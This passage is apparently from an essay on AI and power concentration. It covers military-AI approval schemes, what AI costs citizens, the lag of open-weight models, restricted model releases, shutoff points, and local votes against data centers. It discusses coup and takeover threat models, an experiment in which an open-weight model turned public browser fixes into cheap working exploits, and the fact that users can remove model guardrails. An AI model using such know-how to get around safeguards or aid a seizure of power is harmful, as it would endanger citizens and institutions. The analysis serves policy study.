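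Citizens would also need something more durable than a promise. Sudan's generals signed an agreement and broke it when they had the chance, and a ruler with an automated army would have even less reason to keep his word. Forethought recommends that nobody be able to command enough military AI for a coup, and that orders require the approval of several officials, possibly with a veto for judges. If five officials must all approve an order, and each does so with probability 0.9, the order goes ahead 59% of the time, the same as with five human units in the calculation above. But a ruler could find five loyal officials much more easily than five loyal battalions, so someone else must appoint the officials.

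## Who has the stronger AI, and who can switch it off

Citizens who want to restrain a ruler with AI depend on whoever makes it. More than a billion people now use AI, but even a daily user may have a much weaker model than the government, rely on a company that can cut off access, or have too little money to run more than a few copies.

### What the public can afford

AI that was the best available a year or two ago is now very cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026, for the research group Epoch AI) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a standard AI test has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

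Lower prices help citizens most with jobs of a fixed size. Suppose a watchdog wants to check a million government contracts for companies owned by ministers' relatives, and checking each contract costs as much as answering one exam question. The job would cost $300,000 at the first price and $400 at the second. As with Revisor's count of Russian voters, the government couldn't undo the result by buying more AI.

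Real work costs more than this. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy, and one reader of their article noted that real tasks also involve failed attempts and a person to check the output. Another reader noted that AI companies lose money, so the price may be low partly because investors subsidize it.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year, even as any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. A small group can therefore rarely afford the best AI, but it may not have to wait long for the same abilities to become affordable. In an illustration from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a new ability that costs $50,000 at first costs $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. A year's wait matters little for auditing contracts but a great deal in an uprising that lasts eighteen days.

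### How far behind the public is

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's permission, trail the best closed models by some months, though estimates of the gap vary with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates the gap separately for general ability and for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government institute's estimate for hacking, and *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks.

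| Source | What it measured | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |
| UK institute, reported by Semafor | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

The last two rows suggest that the smaller estimates may be too favourable to open-weight models. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on public questions, but not on questions they have never seen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before.

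All these figures also compare open-weight models with closed models that outsiders can test, so they leave out the stronger models companies are still using only internally. If a company used a new model privately for three months and open-weight models took another four months to match it, the public would be seven months behind the company's own staff.

The supply of open-weight models also depends on a few companies' choices. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the strongest open-weight models came from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. Alibaba has released many open-weight models, but it offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a paid online service. A government could also pressure its companies to stop releasing open-weight models. People would keep the copies they already had, but those copies would fall further behind the newest models each month.

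### Many copies of the same model

Two groups with the same model can be unequal in power if one can run far more copies of it. A ministry that spends $10 million on AI agents can run 10,000 times as many as a tenants' group that spends $1,000, and a 13-fold price cut leaves that ratio unchanged. The extra agents would help the ministry most on tasks where quantity matters, such as searching everybody's messages or flooding a public consultation.

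Computing power is the least equally distributed part of AI. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Even powerful states differ greatly. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia, China, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, in Tennessee. Forethought calculates that if AI came to need no more computation than a human brain for the same work, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030.

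Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run agents grew by 4.6 times in the past year, but that may not make it easier for citizens to get. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than supply. Companies that cannot serve everyone will probably serve their largest customers first, including governments.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Keeping a model from the public can be a sensible precaution and still concentrate power. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, citing a large increase in its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

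A review Epoch AI published that June supports part of Anthropic's reasoning. Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. In a later experiment, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that anyone can download, to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, and a victim had to click only once. A police force that wanted to break into journalists' laptops could easily afford such attacks.

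But during those two months, a private company decided who could use the best tool for defending software. A bank or a large software firm is an obvious choice for such a list. A small human rights group worried about spyware is less obvious, as is an opposition party, especially in a country whose government is a good customer. The restriction probably helped such groups too, because the selected organisations fixed software that everyone uses. But these groups had no say in the restriction and couldn't check whether someone on the list was using the model for other purposes.

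The later safeguards were a better compromise because they restricted certain requests rather than whole groups of people. But the provider still has to judge which requests are dangerous, and an activist trying to understand how spyware works may ask much the same questions as someone trying to write it.

Restricting the best models also seems likely to delay wider access to similar abilities by months, not years. GLM-5.3 matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. It may not have caught up with Mythos itself, because Mythos was so far ahead of the trend.

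### Who can switch it off

A ruler who cannot match the public's AI might still be able to take it away. Open-weight models make this harder only in some ways.

| Point of control | What someone can do with it | Do open-weight models remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Ban a user, log requests, refuse some of them | Yes, for people who run their own copy |
| App stores | Remove an app from a whole country | Mostly on computers, less on phones |
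| National licensing | Forbid AI services that the state has not approved | No, but bans are harder to enforce |
| Internet shutdown | Cut people off from remote AI and from one another | Only in part |
| Chips | Limit who can buy the hardware | No |

During Russia's September 2021 election, the authorities threatened local staff at Apple and Google. The companies then removed an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party's. An AI assistant that reached people only through those two companies' app stores would be just as easy to remove.

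Licensing restricts providers first. China has required public chatbots to register with the authorities since 2023, and companies that want to stay in business build the censorship into their own products. Someone who downloads an unapproved model avoids that censorship but may be committing a crime, as Iranians are when they use unlicensed satellite internet. Such laws can deter people even if few are caught.

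During an internet shutdown, a downloaded model keeps working, but its users can't send anything online. In Sudan's 2019 blackout, a model on a laptop could have drafted and translated the neighbourhood committees' leaflets and answered questions about gunshot wounds. But nobody in Khartoum could have used it to find out whether people in other cities were still marching.

Citizens also need a computer that can run the model. The strongest open-weight models are too large for ordinary computers, though Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best models that fit on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. Such a card costs more than many people in Sudan or Madagascar earn in months. A movement could share a few machines, but the police could seize them.

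Provider control can also protect citizens. A company that can ban protesters can also ban a secret police force, and a general cannot easily override its model's refusal to help with a coup. But Semafor notes that users can remove an open-weight model's guardrails, so the law-following AI described earlier would offer little protection against a government that ran its own modified copy.

### Three ways to distribute strong AI

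People who worry about power concentration disagree about what to do with the strongest models. Some would release them openly. Others would share them among a limited number of institutions that can check one another, such as courts, legislatures, auditors and rival companies. Others would keep them tightly restricted.

The case for releasing AI models openly is that nobody can then revoke access to them. A president cannot order an AI company to cut off the opposition if the opposition already has the model's files. Independent researchers can also examine the model for hidden loyalties, and competition keeps prices low. The objection is that open release gives would-be usurpers the same permanent access. A faction of officers with few supporters could use the model to plan a coup or break into the army's computers.

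The danger of releasing strong AI openly depends on who is likely to seize power. Forethought thinks the greatest threat comes from heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. They will usually have strong AI whatever the public gets, so open release gives them less than it gives everyone else. It adds more to the threat from outsiders, who would otherwise have nothing comparable. Open release also does more harm where attack is easier than defence, because one person with a dangerous biological or hacking tool can injure millions of people even if they have it too.

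Tightly restricting access deals with that danger. A few laboratories are easier to guard than a billion laptops, and a mistake about a model's abilities is easier to correct if nobody outside has a copy. But restriction creates the exclusive access that Forethought fears. Forethought warns that executives or officials could demand such access on grounds of security, and outsiders would find it hard to tell an honest safety precaution from the first step in a seizure of power.

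Forethought recommends the middle course. AI companies would share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, and tell them what the models can do and how the companies are using their computing power. Legislatures would hire enough technical staff to understand this information. Governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Forethought argues that even powerful leaders have reason to agree to this in advance, because none of them knows who would end up in control.

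A rough calculation shows the appeal of giving a limited number of institutions access to the model. Suppose each institution with access has a 2% chance per year of leaking the model and a 30% chance of noticing if somebody else uses it to prepare a coup. If these chances are independent, they combine as follows.

| Institutions with access | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that at least one notices a plot |
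|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 5 | 10% | 83% |
| 10 | 18% | 97% |
| 50 | 64% | Nearly 100% |

Increasing the number of holders from one to ten more than triples the chance of catching a plot. A further increase to fifty barely improves that chance but makes a leak more likely than not. These numbers are invented, and real institutions are less independent than the holders in this example. If one president appoints the judges, the auditors and the regulator, ten holders may notice no more than two would. A provider that serves all ten could also cut them all off at once.

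Another weakness of the middle course is that somebody has to choose the institutions. A list of a court, a ministry and three large companies leaves out the unions, opposition parties and newspapers that did much of the checking in Tunisia and Nepal.

The best policy probably depends on what the AI is used for. Explaining laws, searching contracts and helping people agree on a programme are useful to citizens and not very dangerous. Models a few months behind the frontier do these tasks well, so there is a strong case for releasing those models openly. For advanced hacking or weapons design, sharing among independent institutions looks safer than either alternative. But one general model may do all of these things, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards that block the dangerous uses.

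### Voting against data centers

Citizens can also check AI companies without using AI. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states voted on 41 local measures about data centers, the buildings full of chips that AI runs on, and chose to limit them in 40 (Sanchez, 2026, *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). In Trenton, Ohio, about 80% of voters chose to ban facilities that draw more than 25 megawatts.

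The industry lost despite its political spending. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) describes a network of political groups, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that spent millions on races across the country with little success.

These results overstate how hostile Americans in general are, because most of the measures (31 of 38 in a September count) had qualified through citizens' petitions, which people organise where opposition is already strong. But the anger was affecting developers even before the vote. Fortune (2026) reported in January that those who feared losing a zoning fight were thinking of selling their sites.

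The votes worked for much the same reason that strikes do. AI companies still need land, water, electricity and permission to build, which local people can refuse. Residents also had a simple demand, "not in this town", and people who disagree about everything else can sign the same petition. *AI and countervailing power in the UK* (Ibison) reports that campaigners, academics and trade unionists at a 2024 workshop complained that they lacked a simple demand for AI as a whole, which made it hard to build a coalition.

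This power is narrow, though. A town can decide where a data center goes but not who controls the AI inside it, and a company that loses in Ohio can build in another state or abroad. Widespread refusal might even make AI less equally distributed, because if computing power became scarcer, the largest companies and governments could outbid everyone else for it.

AI tools played some part in the opposition, but there is no sign that they decided any vote. Gizmodo's *Some Locals Are Using AI to Protest Against Data Centers* describes how two Ohio residents used them. Jessica Sharp, a social worker, transcribed meetings and learned how to do legal research, and Jessica Baker, an estate agent, wrote requests for public records with ChatGPT. A Jessica Baker also co-founded Conserve Ohio, which backed ten of the successful measures, but she may be a different person. Writing records requests is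 a good use of AI for people with jobs and small children, but Sharp said the developers had a lead of several years.

Most of the organising used older methods. Campaign groups counted 268 local opposition groups on Facebook by the spring, according to a report described in OK Energy Today's *Growing technology battles* (2026). Volunteers also knocked on doors, and one organiser in Florida told Mahoney that people brought up data centers and utility bills almost every time. They were already angry about their bills, as Kenyans had been about new taxes. To find out what AI added, researchers would have to compare towns where campaigners used it heavily with similar towns where they did not.

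Officials have the same tools. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, had ChatGPT turn data center rules proposed by another county into a local law. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the law referred to a zoning district the city does not have. The city's water superintendent did not recognise one of the law's fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the law.

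Sanchez, who writes about town planning, doubts that AI caused the voters' frustration but thinks it has made public comments harder to trust. Ballots avoid this problem because officials check that each voter is registered and count each vote once.
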